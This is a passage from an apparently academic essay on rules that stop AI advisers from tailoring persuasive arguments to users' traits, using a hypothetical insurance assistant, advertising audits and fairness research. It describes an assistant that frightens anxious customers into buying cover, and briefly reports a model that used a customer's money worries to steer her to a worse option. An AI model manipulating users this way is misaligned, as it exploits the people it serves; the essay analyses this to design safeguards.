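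Dropping proxies one at a time quickly becomes hopeless, because weak clues can be combined into an accurate guess. Suppose the two groups are equally large and each clue points to the right temperament 70% of the time. If the clues' errors are independent, a majority vote of three clues is right 78% of the time, and a vote of eleven is right 92% of the time. Real clues overlap, so accuracy would improve more slowly, but a feed has thousands of them, such as the hour someone logs on and how long they pause over a headline.

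Nor does anybody have to tell the system to combine them, since a sales target already rewards it for working out who is anxious.

### The audit of Special Ad Audiences

A change Facebook made to one of its advertising tools was close to an experiment on whether hiding attributes is enough. Its Lookalike Audiences tool let an advertiser upload a list of people, such as existing customers, and found other users who resembled them. After civil rights groups sued over discriminatory advertising, Facebook agreed in a 2019 settlement to stop using certain demographic features for housing, job and credit advertisements. It called the modified tool Special Ad Audiences.

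Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) tested both tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. They built source lists with a known skew in gender, age, race or political leaning, gave each tool the same kinds of lists, and examined the resulting audiences. Both tools reproduced the skews, although Special Ad Audiences never received the skewed attributes. People of the same gender or age tend to share other traits, and the tool could match on those.

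The researchers deliberately made their lists lopsided, and an ordinary advertiser's list may be more balanced. But a firm whose staff are mostly young men could upload a lopsided list in good faith while looking for more people like its best employees. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to retire the tool and build a system that compares who sees an advertisement with who was eligible to see it.

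The audit is also evidence that Article 26(3) of the DSA is not enough if courts read "using" sensitive data narrowly, but they may read it more broadly. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held, in case C-184/20, that publishing the name of someone's spouse can count as processing data on sexual orientation, because a reader can infer one from the other. That ruling helps when a single fact reveals the trait, but it is less clear how a court would treat ten thousand clicks, none of which reveals anything by itself.

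### What language models pick up from ordinary text

The problem is worse for a chat assistant. Facebook could at least delete the gender column, but an assistant has to read what the user writes, and people reveal such attributes in ordinary sentences.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models the public comments of real Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, age, sex and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and the model infers that he lives in Melbourne, where drivers make them. Anonymising the text first did not solve the problem, because anonymising tools look for names and places and miss remarks like this one. The 85% figure somewhat overstates how well the models would do on users in general. Human labellers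 supplied the correct answers by reading the comments, so the figure covers only people whose comments contained enough information for a careful reader to infer the attribute.

Dialect alone can change a model's judgement of a person. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed models text in African American English and in standard American English, and asked them about the writer. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, though the text never mentioned race. Some of the same models gave positive descriptions of Black people when asked about them directly. A company that tested its assistant only with explicit mentions of race could easily miss this bias.

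Personality is much harder to infer. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate the Big Five traits from people's Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own questionnaire scores. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) tested newer models on 555 interviews and found no correlation above 0.27.

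A correlation of 0.29 is too weak to predict much about any one person. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, a model that sorts people into a more anxious half and a less anxious half will be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the insurer's assistant applied policy T using these guesses, the gap between truly anxious and truly calm customers would shrink from 40 points to between 7 and 8.

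That is fairly reassuring about personality, at least for now, but not about distress. A personality questionnaire measures what someone is like in general. A usually calm customer whose kitchen flooded this morning will get a low score for anxiety but write a frantic message. The assistant responds to the message, so its weakness at guessing questionnaire scores doesn't protect her.

### Checking the rule takes the data that the ban removes

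If hiding an attribute doesn't guarantee equal treatment, someone has to compare what different groups of users see, which requires knowing who is in each group. A company that stopped recording religion to comply with the law has therefore also lost its means of checking whether religion still affects what users see.

The auditor could estimate the trait instead, but labeling errors can make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose there are equal numbers of anxious and calm customers, and she labels 80% of each group correctly. Under policy T, 82% of the customers she labels anxious hear about risk first ($0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5$), compared with 58% of those she labels calm. She measures a gap of 24 points when the true gap is 40. With the same error rate, a true gap of 8 points would measure as 4.8 and pass a five-point limit.

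If she knows her error rate, she can correct for this by dividing the measured gap by 0.6, which is $2 \times 0.8 - 1$. The correction assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to how the assistant treats people. That assumption fails when she and the assistant rely on the same evidence. When the assistant responds to worried wording, an auditor who also labels customers by their wording will measure the full 40-point gap, though the gap between truly anxious and truly calm customers is 28 points. Error rates may also differ between groups. Peters and Matz found that the models read several traits more accurately in women and younger people, so the same audit could be more accurate for some users than for others.

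Children are the clearest example of the problem, because a company that must treat minors differently has to identify them. Jones (2026), in *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*, reports that OpenAI built a model to predict from behaviour whether a user is a minor. It adds protections automatically, and adults flagged by mistake can submit a photo to have them removed. The EU's proposed KIDS Act would require real age checks, and the National Law Review's *The EU KIDS Act* points out that this means processing data about adults and minors at scale. The EDPB tries to limit the harm by telling platforms not to rely on the DSA's child-safety article alone to justify storing users' estimated ages permanently.

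Lawmakers can avoid all this by binding only companies that already know a user's attributes. The two articles of the proposed Digital Fairness Act do so, since traders need not process extra data to learn who is a minor or vulnerable. But this gives companies a reason not to find out. According to the National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026), Minnesota's limits on targeted advertising to teenagers apply when a company has actual knowledge of their age, while Maryland's also apply if it should have known. Maryland's standard removes that incentive, but it gives companies a reason to estimate every user's age.

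*Digital Fairness in the EU*, by the digital rights group EFF, argues for limiting data use by default instead of verifying ages, so that children don't have to prove their age to avoid being profiled. This works well for advertising, but an AI adviser can't limit data use in the same way because it has to read a user's message to answer it.

A regulator could instead define the forbidden attribute as the system's own estimate of the user. If the assistant computes an anxiety score, an auditor can check whether the choice of argument changes with the score, without finding out who is really anxious. This check is easy and worth having, but a system that responds directly to worried wording, without computing a score, would pass it.

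The remaining option is to collect the trait for the audit and keep it away from the product. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows something like this for systems it classes as high-risk. Their developers may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias when no other data is enough, and must delete it afterwards. A chatbot selling home insurance probably isn't high-risk, so its owner would need another legal basis, most likely the consent of volunteers.

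Volunteers can tell an outside auditor their religion or politics once, and the company never has to see the answers. A questionnaire is nearly useless for distress, because people in a crisis don't stop to fill one in. It works better for the auditor to write a frantic message and a calm version that asks the same thing, then send both to the assistant many times.

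## What users lose when tailoring is forbidden

An invariance rule can stop an assistant from manipulating people, but also from telling them what they need to hear. How much users lose depends largely on which definition the rule uses, and a rule-maker can estimate the loss in advance. For the insurer's customers, the loss ranges from nothing to 40 helpful openings in every 100.

### Counting helpful openings

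The assistant's opening argument counts as helpful if it fits the customer's house. An argument about risk fits the 40 customers in old houses, and an argument about cost fits the 60 in new ones. An assistant that knows the age of each house can give all 100 customers a helpful opening. It doesn't need to know who is anxious, so these customers lose nothing under conditional invariance given the house.

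Equal shares costs them at least 20 helpful openings. Suppose a share $s$ of each group hears risk first, with $s$ somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. Among the 50 anxious customers, 30 live in old houses, so the assistant can give all $50s$ of its risk openings to people in old houses. Those are all helpful, as are the cost openings for the 20 in new houses. Among the 50 calm customers, only 10 live in old houses. The other $50s - 10$ risk openings have to go to people in new houses, which leaves $60 - 50s$ calm customers with a helpful opening. The total is

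$$(50s + 20) + (60 - 50s) = 80,$$

whatever the value of $s$ in that range. Outside the range it is lower.

To reach 80, the assistant must also use the customer's temperament. With $s = 0.2$, it leads with risk for every calm customer in an old house but for only a third of the anxious customers whose pipes are just as old.

The bluntest rule requires the assistant to use the same distribution of openings for every customer. If it leads with risk with probability $p$ and otherwise with cost, then on average $40p + 60(1 - p) = 60 - 20p$ customers get a helpful opening. It does best at $p = 0$, always leading with cost, which helps 60 customers but nobody in an old house.

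| Rule, with the best policy it allows | Anxious customers helped (of 50) | Calm customers helped (of 50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional invariance given the house | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Equal shares, 20% hear risk first | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Equal shares, 60% hear risk first | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| One distribution for everybody | 20 | 40 | 60 |

By the same count, policy H helps 72 customers and policy T helps 54, so replacing T with even the bluntest rule, H, would help 18 more.

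If the assistant doesn't know the age of the house, temperament becomes a useful clue, because most anxious customers live in old houses and most calm ones in new ones. Leading with risk for the anxious and cost for the calm helps $30 + 40 = 70$ customers, while ignoring temperament helps at most 60. A ban on using temperament would therefore leave at least 10 fewer customers with a helpful opening, unless the assistant asked how old the house is.

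The test for unfair goals proposed by Jørgensen and colleagues gives a general way to calculate this. Let $V(x)$ be the greatest benefit that any policy can achieve using only the permitted features, and $V(x, a)$ the greatest benefit it can achieve using the attribute as well. The loss from conditional invariance is

$$V(x, a) - V(x).$$

When this difference is above zero, the attribute has "value of information". For helpful openings the difference is zero when the assistant knows the house and 10 when it doesn't. In the earlier example about sales, where knowing customers' temperaments raised the maximum from 22 to 25, the difference is 3. Those three sales are the insurer's loss, though, and they don't belong in an estimate of what customers lose. (Cen and Shah treat the platform's cost separately, and argue that it can be small.)

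### Estimating the loss for a real system

With real customers, the insurer doesn't know in advance which argument suits whom. It could find out by running a trial in which the assistant picks its opening at random for each customer, then checking which customers each opening helped. The measure has to reflect the customer's interest, so the insurer can't use whether she bought the cover. It might be able to use whether she could explain afterwards what the cover pays for.

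If about half of customers pass the comprehension check, the trial needs roughly 1,600 people per opening to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the two openings. That is 3,200 people in each of the four groups. The smallest group, calm customers in old houses, makes up a tenth of the total, so the trial would need about 32,000 customers.

Noise also makes tailoring look better than it is. If an analyst picks whichever opening scored higher in each group, some of those openings will have scored higher by chance, and she will overestimate the gain from tailoring. She can avoid this by choosing the openings with half of the data and scoring them on the other half.

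Once the analyst has these estimates, finding the best policy that a rule allows is fairly easy. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove that for most of the causal definitions, this task reduces to a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The calculation that produced 80 is a very small linear program.

### A theorem about fair admissions

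A more discouraging result in the same paper is that policies that satisfy several popular causal definitions of fairness are almost always "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning there is an available alternative that everyone judging the policy would prefer.

The setting is a college that can admit only a fixed share of its applicants. The people judging its policy all want students who will graduate. They also like diversity to different degrees, though none of them dislikes it. For each of them, the value of admitting an applicant with features $x$ is

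$$u(x) = P(\text{graduates if admitted} \mid x) + \lambda \cdot g(x),$$

where $g(x)$ is 1 for applicants from an underrepresented group and 0 for others. The weight $\lambda$ is zero or more and varies from one person to the next.

Everyone agrees on how to rank applicants within a group, so any sensible policy sets a cutoff for each group and admits the people above it. With two groups, the college has two cutoffs to choose. A fairness definition called counterfactual equalized odds requires the college to admit the same share of each group's would-be graduates and the same share of each group's would-be dropouts. Together with the limit on places, that makes three conditions, which two cutoffs could meet only by coincidence. A policy that satisfies the definition must therefore reject some applicants in favour of others from the same group whom everyone ranks lower.

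"Almost always" means that if the make-up of the applicant pool were drawn at random, the chance of such a coincidence would be zero. The theorem also assumes that applicants' values are spread smoothly, without large numbers of people tied at exactly the same value. It covers counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness (which compares applicants who would fare alike if admitted and alike if rejected), and path-specific fairness (which includes counterfactual fairness as a special case). A weaker definition, which requires only that the same share of each group's rejected applicants would have graduated if admitted, is sometimes an exception.

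Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants. For every definition of fairness they tried, another policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class than the policy that satisfied the definition. Under counterfactual fairness, the college's best option was to admit applicants by lottery.

Counterfactual fairness requires an applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance across all the versions of her that might have existed if her race had been different. If those versions could have any test score, this requirement turns admission into a lottery. No version of the applicant with the highest chance can have a higher chance than she does, so the average can equal hers only if every version has the same chance. Repeating the argument for other applicants gives everyone the same chance.

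The argument fails if changing a person's race would shift the score by the same number of points for everyone, because the college can then set the groups' cutoffs that many points apart. The corrected version of policy Q made the same kind of adjustment when it subtracted two questions from every anxious customer's count.

### Does the theorem apply to arguments?

The result doesn't apply directly, because its proof depends on a limited number of places, and advice has no such limit. When the assistant gives one customer a helpful opening, nobody else has to go without.

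Removing the limit doesn't solve the fairness definitions' problems, however. If customers don't compete for arguments, everyone who cares about helpfulness can agree that the best policy is to give each customer the argument that fits. Customers lose something under every rule that forbids this policy, and only under those rules. This is why, in the insurer's case, customers lose 20 helpful openings under equal shares and none under conditional invariance.

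Helpful openings aren't scarce in the way admissions places are, which arguably makes an unnecessary loss harder to defend. In admissions, the people judging the policy would prefer the alternative, but some applicants would lose their places under it and presumably wouldn't welcome the change. The insurer can go from 80 helpful openings to 100 without making any customer worse off, so a rule that keeps it at 80 is levelling down.

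The preference for diversity also has no obvious counterpart in advice. Nobody wants to increase the number of anxious people who hear about burst pipes for its own sake. The theorem is a more serious warning for job advertisements, which are much closer to admissions because an advertiser's budget buys a limited number of views and many people want more women to see the well-paid jobs.

The lottery result carries over more easily because its proof doesn't depend on the limit on places. If anxiety unevenly affects everything the assistant knows, a counterfactual rule allows at most 60 helpful openings. If anxiety doesn't affect where people live, the rule allows all 100. So a rule-maker who adopts counterfactual fairness without first establishing what anxiety affects can't say whether customers will lose no helpful openings or at least 40.

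Both results are about exact equality, and neither establishes a minimum loss. Users might lose very little under a rule that allows differences of a few percentage points.

### When customers gain from selective arguments

People can draw conclusions from a seller's choice of argument. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2020), in *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure*, model sellers and political campaigners who choose true information to suit each person, and find that the targeted person often benefits.

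In a model by Hoffmann and colleagues, a product has two features, and a customer has time to learn about only one of them. She buys if she expects the two together to be worth more than her alternative. A seller that has studied her describes the feature she values more, while a seller that knows nothing about her describes one at random. One of their examples is a ski resort that shows family activities to parents and parties to younger snowboarders.

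How much a customer values a product depends on whether she is wary, meaning that she realises the seller chose which feature to mention to suit her. Suppose the product has two features, each worth between 0 and 100 pounds to her, with every value equally likely, and the seller tells her about one worth 80. A wary customer infers that the other is worth less than 80, so she guesses 40 and values the product at 120 pounds. An unwary customer thinks the seller chose at random, so she guesses 50 and values it at 130.

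The model's formulas give the following results for customers with a poor alternative, worth 60 pounds, and for those with a better one, worth 100 pounds. "Outcome" is the average value of what customers end up with, whether they buy the product or take the alternative.

| Feature the seller describes | Outcome, alternative worth 60 | Share who buy | Outcome, alternative worth 100 | Share who buy |
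|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | 100.5 pounds | 90% | 112.5 pounds | 50% |
| The better one, wary customers | 103.2 pounds | 84% | 114.8 pounds | 56% |
| The better one, unwary customers | 100.5 pounds | 99% | 112.5 pounds | 75% |

Wary customers gain from being targeted in both cases, because when the best thing a seller can tell them about its product is unimpressive, they can infer that the rest is no better. Hoffmann and colleagues show that wary customers gain under most of the standard probability distributions.

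Targeting leads unwary customers to buy more products that they should have turned down, but also to turn down fewer that they should have bought. If all values are equally likely, the two effects cancel exactly, so these customers' outcomes in the table are the same as with a random feature. If middling values are more common than extreme ones, as with a bell curve, unwary customers gain when their alternative is better than the average product and lose when it is worse, which is when they would have been inclined to buy anyway.

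Competition can protect unwary customers. If several similar sellers each describe their product's better features, an unwary customer overrates every product but ranks them in the same order as a wary customer would, and so picks the same one.

Privacy rules can leave customers worse off in this model. Take the seller whose customers have an alternative worth 60 pounds. It would sell to 90% of them if they knew it was choosing at random, but only to 84% of wary customers, who know that it selects. It can't credibly promise to choose at random, because if customers believed the promise, it could secretly select and sell to 99%. If a law requires the customer's consent before the seller collects her data, the seller can show that it isn't selecting by not asking. Its sales then rise to 90%, but its wary customers end up with 100.5 pounds instead of 103.2.

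Hoffmann and colleagues list three circumstances that favour consent rules: little or uneven competition, unwary customers, and sellers that can charge each customer a different price. Individual pricing matters because a seller without rivals can charge a customer more once it knows how much she values the product, and so take the benefit she would have gained from being better informed.

The insurer's customers don't look well protected. They are probably unwary, since few participants in the experiment on commercial persuasion noticed the steering. And the alternative to extended cover is often no cover, so competition between sellers can't offset customers' mistakes.

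A more basic reason not to read the model as a defence of policy T is that it assumes the most persuasive fact about a product is the one that matters most to the customer. What a customer values is information like the age of her house, and conditional invariance would let a seller use it. But the argument about burst pipes persuades an anxious customer in a new house even though it matters little to her. The model supports tailoring to people's circumstances but doesn't cover tailoring to their weaknesses.

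### Do people get better advice from an assistant that knows them?

For chatbots, the best trial so far, a five-day test of relationship advice by Akbulut and colleagues, found little benefit from personal information. Participants rated both personalised chatbots as knowing them better, by 0.67 of a standard deviation for the one with summaries of earlier conversations and 0.79 for the one with a questionnaire. But personalisation made little difference to how competent or useful they found the chatbot, and they didn't find its replies more appropriate.

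After the first session, participants were less inclined to take the personalised chatbots' advice, by 0.35 and 0.41 of a standard deviation. The researchers suggest that advice from a machine that seems to know you can feel presumptuous. But, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the chatbot that relied on earlier conversations had none to use on the first day. It had only its instructions to personalise, so the instructions might have put people off. The gap narrowed over the week, most clearly for the chatbot with the questionnaire.

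The questionnaire chatbot may have had one advantage. After five days, users of the other two chatbots were less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, but its users were not.

These results suggest that most users would lose little if an assistant were forbidden to use a stored profile. But the trial measured what people thought of the advice, not whether it was good. All three chatbots could also respond to whatever a participant told them during a conversation of 15 to 20 minutes. Users could lose much more under a rule that prevented this.

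Tailoring is more likely to benefit users when the message is about health, since people usually gain from being persuaded to follow good health advice. Matz and colleagues tested some personality-matched health messages, but ratings of persuasiveness and willingness to pay or donate can't show whether a tailored message made anyone healthier.

### When equal treatment gives the wrong answer

Training or instructing an assistant to treat everyone the same may make it worse at recognising real differences between groups. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) call this ability "difference awareness" and test it with eight sets of 2,000 questions each.

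The right answer singles out a group in half of the questions and treats the groups alike in the other half. One question describes a clothing shop that bans its staff from wearing anything on their heads, and asks which head covering it may forbid a job applicant to wear. The shop may forbid a baseball cap but not a hijab, because American employers must make reasonable allowances for religious practice. Four of the tests concern facts or law, as this question does. The other four depend on value judgements, such as whether someone should try to raise the number of Black Americans in a profession where they are underrepresented.

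Two scores summarise the results. Let $A$ be the number of times that a model correctly singles out a group, and $F$ the number of times that it singles one out when it should have treated them alike. Then

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A + F}.$$

The second score penalizes models that pick a group when no group is the right answer. A model that picked the right group whenever there was one, but also picked a group in all 1,000 questions where there wasn't, would get 1 on the first score and 0.5 on the second. Guessing gets a third on both.

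Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored 0.95 or higher on older fairness tests but rarely reached 0.75 on the new ones. The older tests missed the problem because most of them (32 of the 37 reviewed) reward a model for ignoring groups. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores.

Instructions to be unbiased mostly made models' DiffAware scores worse. One prompt stated that it was "NOT legal to take into account ANY protected characteristics", which is roughly what a company might write to comply with an invariance rule with little effort. Under prompts like these, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in some occupation would switch to saying that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences instead led them to report differences that didn't exist.

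Newer models seem to do better when they consider the question in two steps. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, first decide whether the situation called for treating groups differently and then answer. They used only the four tests that depend on value judgements. The two-step method had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and test, beating several kinds of single-step prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise differences but use equal treatment as a shortcut when they have to do both steps at once.

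The two steps didn't always help. Sometimes the model took the shortcut in the first step instead, deciding too readily that the groups should be treated alike. Even when the researchers corrected the first step by hand, the final answers didn't necessarily improve. And someone who disagrees with the values behind the tests, for instance on affirmative action, won't see a higher score as progress.

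None of this shows that an invariance rule conflicts with difference awareness, because the test questions mention groups but not who is asking. In the notation of the rule, the hijab is part of the request $r$, and an assistant can give the same correct answer about it to a Muslim, a Christian and an atheist. The two conflict only when the user's own attribute matters to her question, as when a Muslim applicant asks what she may wear to work. A sensible rule would let the assistant use what she has told it in such cases. But a company might implement the rule with a blanket instruction that leads the assistant to deny that her religion makes any difference.

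### Average gains and a few losers

Even if tailoring helped people on average, that wouldn't be enough to justify it. Tailoring arguments to the characters of 100 customers might save 98 of them 2 pounds each but cost the other two 60 pounds each, because the assistant has worked out that those two are easy to frighten. The average customer would still gain 76 pence, so tailoring would look like a success in a trial that reported only the average.

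In practice nobody compensates the losers, even if the winners gain enough to do so, and the losers are unlikely to ask because they don't know what happened. If the gain comes from features such as the age of the house, the 98 can usually keep most of it without anyone exploiting the other two. A defender of tailoring to character would have to show that it brings a benefit that tailoring to people's circumstances can't.

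But concern for a vulnerable minority can also count against a rule. Policy T gives 29 of the 50 anxious customers an opening that fits their house. This is mostly accidental, because the policy leads with risk for nearly all of them and most of them have old pipes. With one distribution for everybody, the assistant does best overall by always leading with cost, which fits only 20 of the anxious customers. The total number of customers who get a fitting opening rises from 54 to 60, but the group the rule was supposed to protect gets worse advice. An estimate of the loss should therefore include a separate figure for each group, especially the one the rule is meant to protect.

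## Which differences between users may count

An invariance rule with no exceptions would require an insurer's assistant to open with the same argument for a customer with seventy-year-old pipes and a customer with new ones. A usable rule therefore has to specify which differences between users the assistant may respond to. This is hard because an exception that allows good advice often also allows the assistant to frighten anxious people into buying cover.

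A rule-maker can list the user features that may count, or limit the system to using what the user has told it. She can also tie the system to a plainer version of the service that the user chose, or require the same arguments for every user while letting the wording vary. Each approach is useful, but a company can abuse any of them.

### Permitted features and permitted routes

Conditional invariance lets the assistant respond to a list of permitted features, but the forbidden attribute may influence some of those features. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a feature a *resolving variable* if we accept the attribute's influence on it as non-discriminatory. Its example is Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and their acceptance rate was slightly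 higher than men's after adjusting for this. If we accept the choice of department as the applicants' own, the overall gap is not evidence of discrimination.

The formal definition uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A system shows *unresolved discrimination* if some chain of arrows runs from the attribute to the system's output without passing through a resolving variable. If the age of the house is the insurer's only resolving variable, temperament may affect the opening argument by influencing where people live, and so the age of their house, but not by influencing how they write.

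This is a sceptical default, because every route is forbidden until someone approves it. Kilbertus and colleagues also describe a benevolent default, which allows every route except those through a named proxy $P$. It requires that

$$P(M = m \mid do(P = p)) = P(M = m \mid do(P = p')),$$

where $do(P = p)$ means setting the proxy to $p$ by hand. If the proxy is worried wording, an auditor can rewrite a message in calm words and see whether the opening changes. But the benevolent default covers only the proxies on the list, and there are far too many clues to anxiety to list. The sceptical default is safer for an adviser, although it blocks useful features until someone thinks of approving them.

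Sometimes the attribute affects the output through both acceptable and unacceptable causal paths. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect along particular paths. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, turn this into a test for individuals, under which a decision is fair to a person if changing their attribute along only the unfair paths would not have changed the decision.

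Suppose the assistant adds the number of safety questions a customer asks, $N$, to the number of worried phrases she uses, $W$, and leads with risk if the total is at least 6. Anxiety adds two questions and three phrases. The regulator approves the route through questions and forbids the route through wording, so the requirement is

$$P(M(N_a, W_{a'}) = m \mid x, a) = P(M(N_a, W_a) = m \mid x, a).$$

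Here $M(N_a, W_{a'})$ is the message she would get if she asked her actual questions but wrote them as she would have with temperament $a'$.

An anxious customer has asked four questions and used four worried phrases, for a total of 8, so she hears about risk first. If she had asked the same questions in the wording she would have used when calm, the total would have been 5 and she would have heard about cost first, so the policy fails. Ordinary counterfactual fairness would also change the questions, and would compare 8 with 3. Chiappa and Gillam's remedy is to use the corrected total of 5, which removes the effect of anxiety on her wording but keeps the one worried phrase she would have written anyway, perhaps about a real damp patch.

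To make this correction, the assistant has to know that she is anxious. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that a system without access to an attribute generally can't remove the attribute's forbidden influence without also losing some of its permitted influence. A law that withholds the attribute from the system therefore hinders the correction.

In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) note that few people object when an online shop recommends chopsticks to East Asian users, but that recommendations based on racial stereotypes can be offensive. Their system keeps the influence of race that runs through cultural taste and tries to remove the rest. Nobody can list every stereotype, so the system learns what to remove partly from items that users report as unfair. Relying on user reports is sensible for offensive products but would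 work badly for true arguments, because people seldom notice that an argument was chosen to suit them.

When a rule lets an assistant respond to a certain feature of its users, the company can abuse that permission by creating the feature itself. Suppose the insurer's assistant is allowed to respond to what a customer has been reading. The insurer's app could show anxious customers stories about floods for a month, and the assistant could then present arguments about risk first because of their reading history. Zhu and colleagues count this kind of influence from earlier recommendations as unfair. A rule for advisers should likewise exclude any feature that the company's own tailoring has produced.

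### What users say and what the system guesses

A simpler exception lets the system use what people tell it but not what it guesses about them. Write $t$ for what the user has told the system for the purpose at hand, and $g$ for the system's guesses about her. The rule is

$$\pi(m \mid r, t, g) = \pi(m \mid r, t, g')$$

for every pair of guesses $g$ and $g'$. A customer who says that her house dates from 1950 can hear about old pipes first. A customer whose typing suggests nerves gets the same mix of openings as anyone else who has told the assistant the same things. The EU's regulation on political advertising draws a similar line.

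The words "for the purpose at hand" are essential. In the airline example from Jiang and colleagues, the customer herself told the assistant that she was short of money, and the model used this to push her towards the worse option. She presumably mentioned it to get advice that suited her budget. A company will be tempted to define the purpose as something like "personalising your experience", which would cover both uses.

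A company can also use selective questions to draw out disclosures. If the assistant asks only nervous-sounding customers what worries them most about their homes, it can get them to state what it had only guessed. To prevent this, the rule has to count the assistant's questions as messages, so that the assistant asks them of anxious and calm customers equally often. Asking everyone the age of their house also helps people who wouldn't have mentioned it because they don't know it matters.

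Even an honest statement can reflect the forbidden trait. An anxious customer may say that her pipes are in a terrible state when a calm one would call the same pipes old but sound. If the assistant takes both at their word, it will lead with risk more often for the anxious customer. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss a similar problem in college admissions, where grades are biased against one group and the fairest available policy uses group membership to correct them. A ban on guesses would prevent such a correction. The insurer would probably do better to ask a more factual question, such as when the pipes were last replaced.

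The boundary between statements and guesses is also unclear in ordinary language. If a customer writes that she has just moved into her grandmother's cottage, any competent adviser will guess that the house is old. The rule has to allow guesses about her circumstances and forbid guesses about her character, but someone must decide which facts belong to which category, and some, such as debt, could belong to either.

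### A baseline that the user chooses

A regulator can compare what a user gets with what she would have got from a plainer version of the same service, instead of comparing her with other users. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) propose this for feeds in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*. The plainer version, or baseline, contains only content the user has agreed to see, such as posts from friends and pages she follows. The platform may filter these posts and add advertisements or suggestions, but the result must stay similar to the baseline. A statistical audit adapted from Cen and Shah's earlier proposal tests whether it does.

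With total variation distance $D$ in place of their test, the requirement for user $u$ is

$$D(\pi_u, \beta_u) \le \delta,$$

where $\beta_u$ is the baseline and $\delta$ is the tolerance. Two users with the same baseline can then differ by at most $2\delta$. Suppose the insurer's baseline is to lead with risk for 90% of customers in old houses, with a tolerance of five points. The assistant could lead with risk for 95% of the anxious ones and 85% of the calm ones, and both groups would be within the limit. A rule-maker who wants the groups to differ by no more than five points has to set the tolerance at two and a half.

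Cen and colleagues have two main reasons for letting the user set the standard. First, they expect a single national standard of acceptable content to fail, because American law protects platforms from being treated as the publishers of what they distribute, and courts have repeatedly struck down laws that restrict speech. A baseline feed doesn't require the government to favour any content. Second, a fixed standard would only move power over the feed from platforms to lawmakers, while a baseline gives some of it to users.

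They admit that what users want may not lead to good outcomes. If someone enjoys conspiracy theories and follows accounts that post them, her baseline will be full of conspiracy theories, and a compliant feed will generally contain them too. They therefore recommend combining the baseline with other regulations.

They also argue that platforms would have an incentive to add variety, because varied feeds are harder for the audit to tell apart. But the audit measures the gap between the two feeds relative to the spread of content in each. If a user's baseline feed is almost all conspiracy theories, the audit leaves the platform very little room to add anything else, so the incentive is weakest for the users who need variety most.

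Platforms also influence the baseline, because they suggest accounts to follow. A platform that suggests alarming accounts to anxious people will change their baselines, and it could then send them alarming posts while staying close to what they supposedly chose.

A chat assistant has no unfiltered feed to use as a baseline. The nearest equivalent is the reply the same model would give without a profile of the user or a sales goal, much like the neutral summaries in *JANUS*. Alternatively, the user could choose settings, such as "always start with the costs". This would respect the user's wishes, but an anxious customer may well choose "warn me about everything that could go wrong", which would give an insurer permission to frighten her.

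### Same arguments, different wording

Most people would let an adviser explain the same thing differently to a teenager and an engineer. To allow this, split the message $m$ into its content $c$ and its wording $w$, and apply the rule only to the content:

$$\pi(c \mid r, x, a) = \pi(c \mid r, x, a').$$

The wording of the arguments may vary with the user. For example, a customer who reads little English can get the same arguments in simpler English or in Polish.

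If $c$ records only which arguments appear, the assistant could include both risk and cost in every reply and still follow policy T by changing which comes first, much as the models in *JANUS* slanted their summaries. So $c$ should also record the order of the arguments. The order of explanation within an argument can usually vary. For instance, some customers could get an example before the general point.

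Length causes a similar problem, because a short reply leaves things out. Suppose the assistant ranks the risk of not buying above the cost of buying for everyone, but gives calm customers both arguments and anxious customers only the first, "to keep things simple". The anxious customers never see the case against buying, even though the ranking is the same for everyone. Even the shortest version should include the best argument on each side.

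Emphasis is harder to control. "A burst pipe can cost more than years of premiums" and "imagine coming home to find your ceiling on the floor" make much the same point, but the second will frighten more people. Simplifying a reply can also slant it unintentionally, for example by replacing a yearly probability with "pipes can burst at any time".

A practical safeguard is to give the component that writes the wording only the customer's language and reading level. With five languages and three reading levels, each argument has 15 approved versions, few enough for people to read and compare.

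A rule that ignores users' emotional state prevents the assistant from being gentler with someone who is distressed. A rule-maker could let the assistant soften its wording for distressed users but never make it more alarming. Even this exception is open to abuse, since a soothing tone could discourage an anxious customer from making a claim. To know whether softer wording is harmless, someone has to judge its effect on the customer's decision.

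### When the user asks the questions

Anxious customers ask more questions about safety, so a rule that required the same conversation whatever the customer's temperament would leave some of those questions unanswered or give calm customers answers they never asked for. The obvious repair is to compare users who have said the same things so far. If $h$ is the transcript up to this point, the rule becomes

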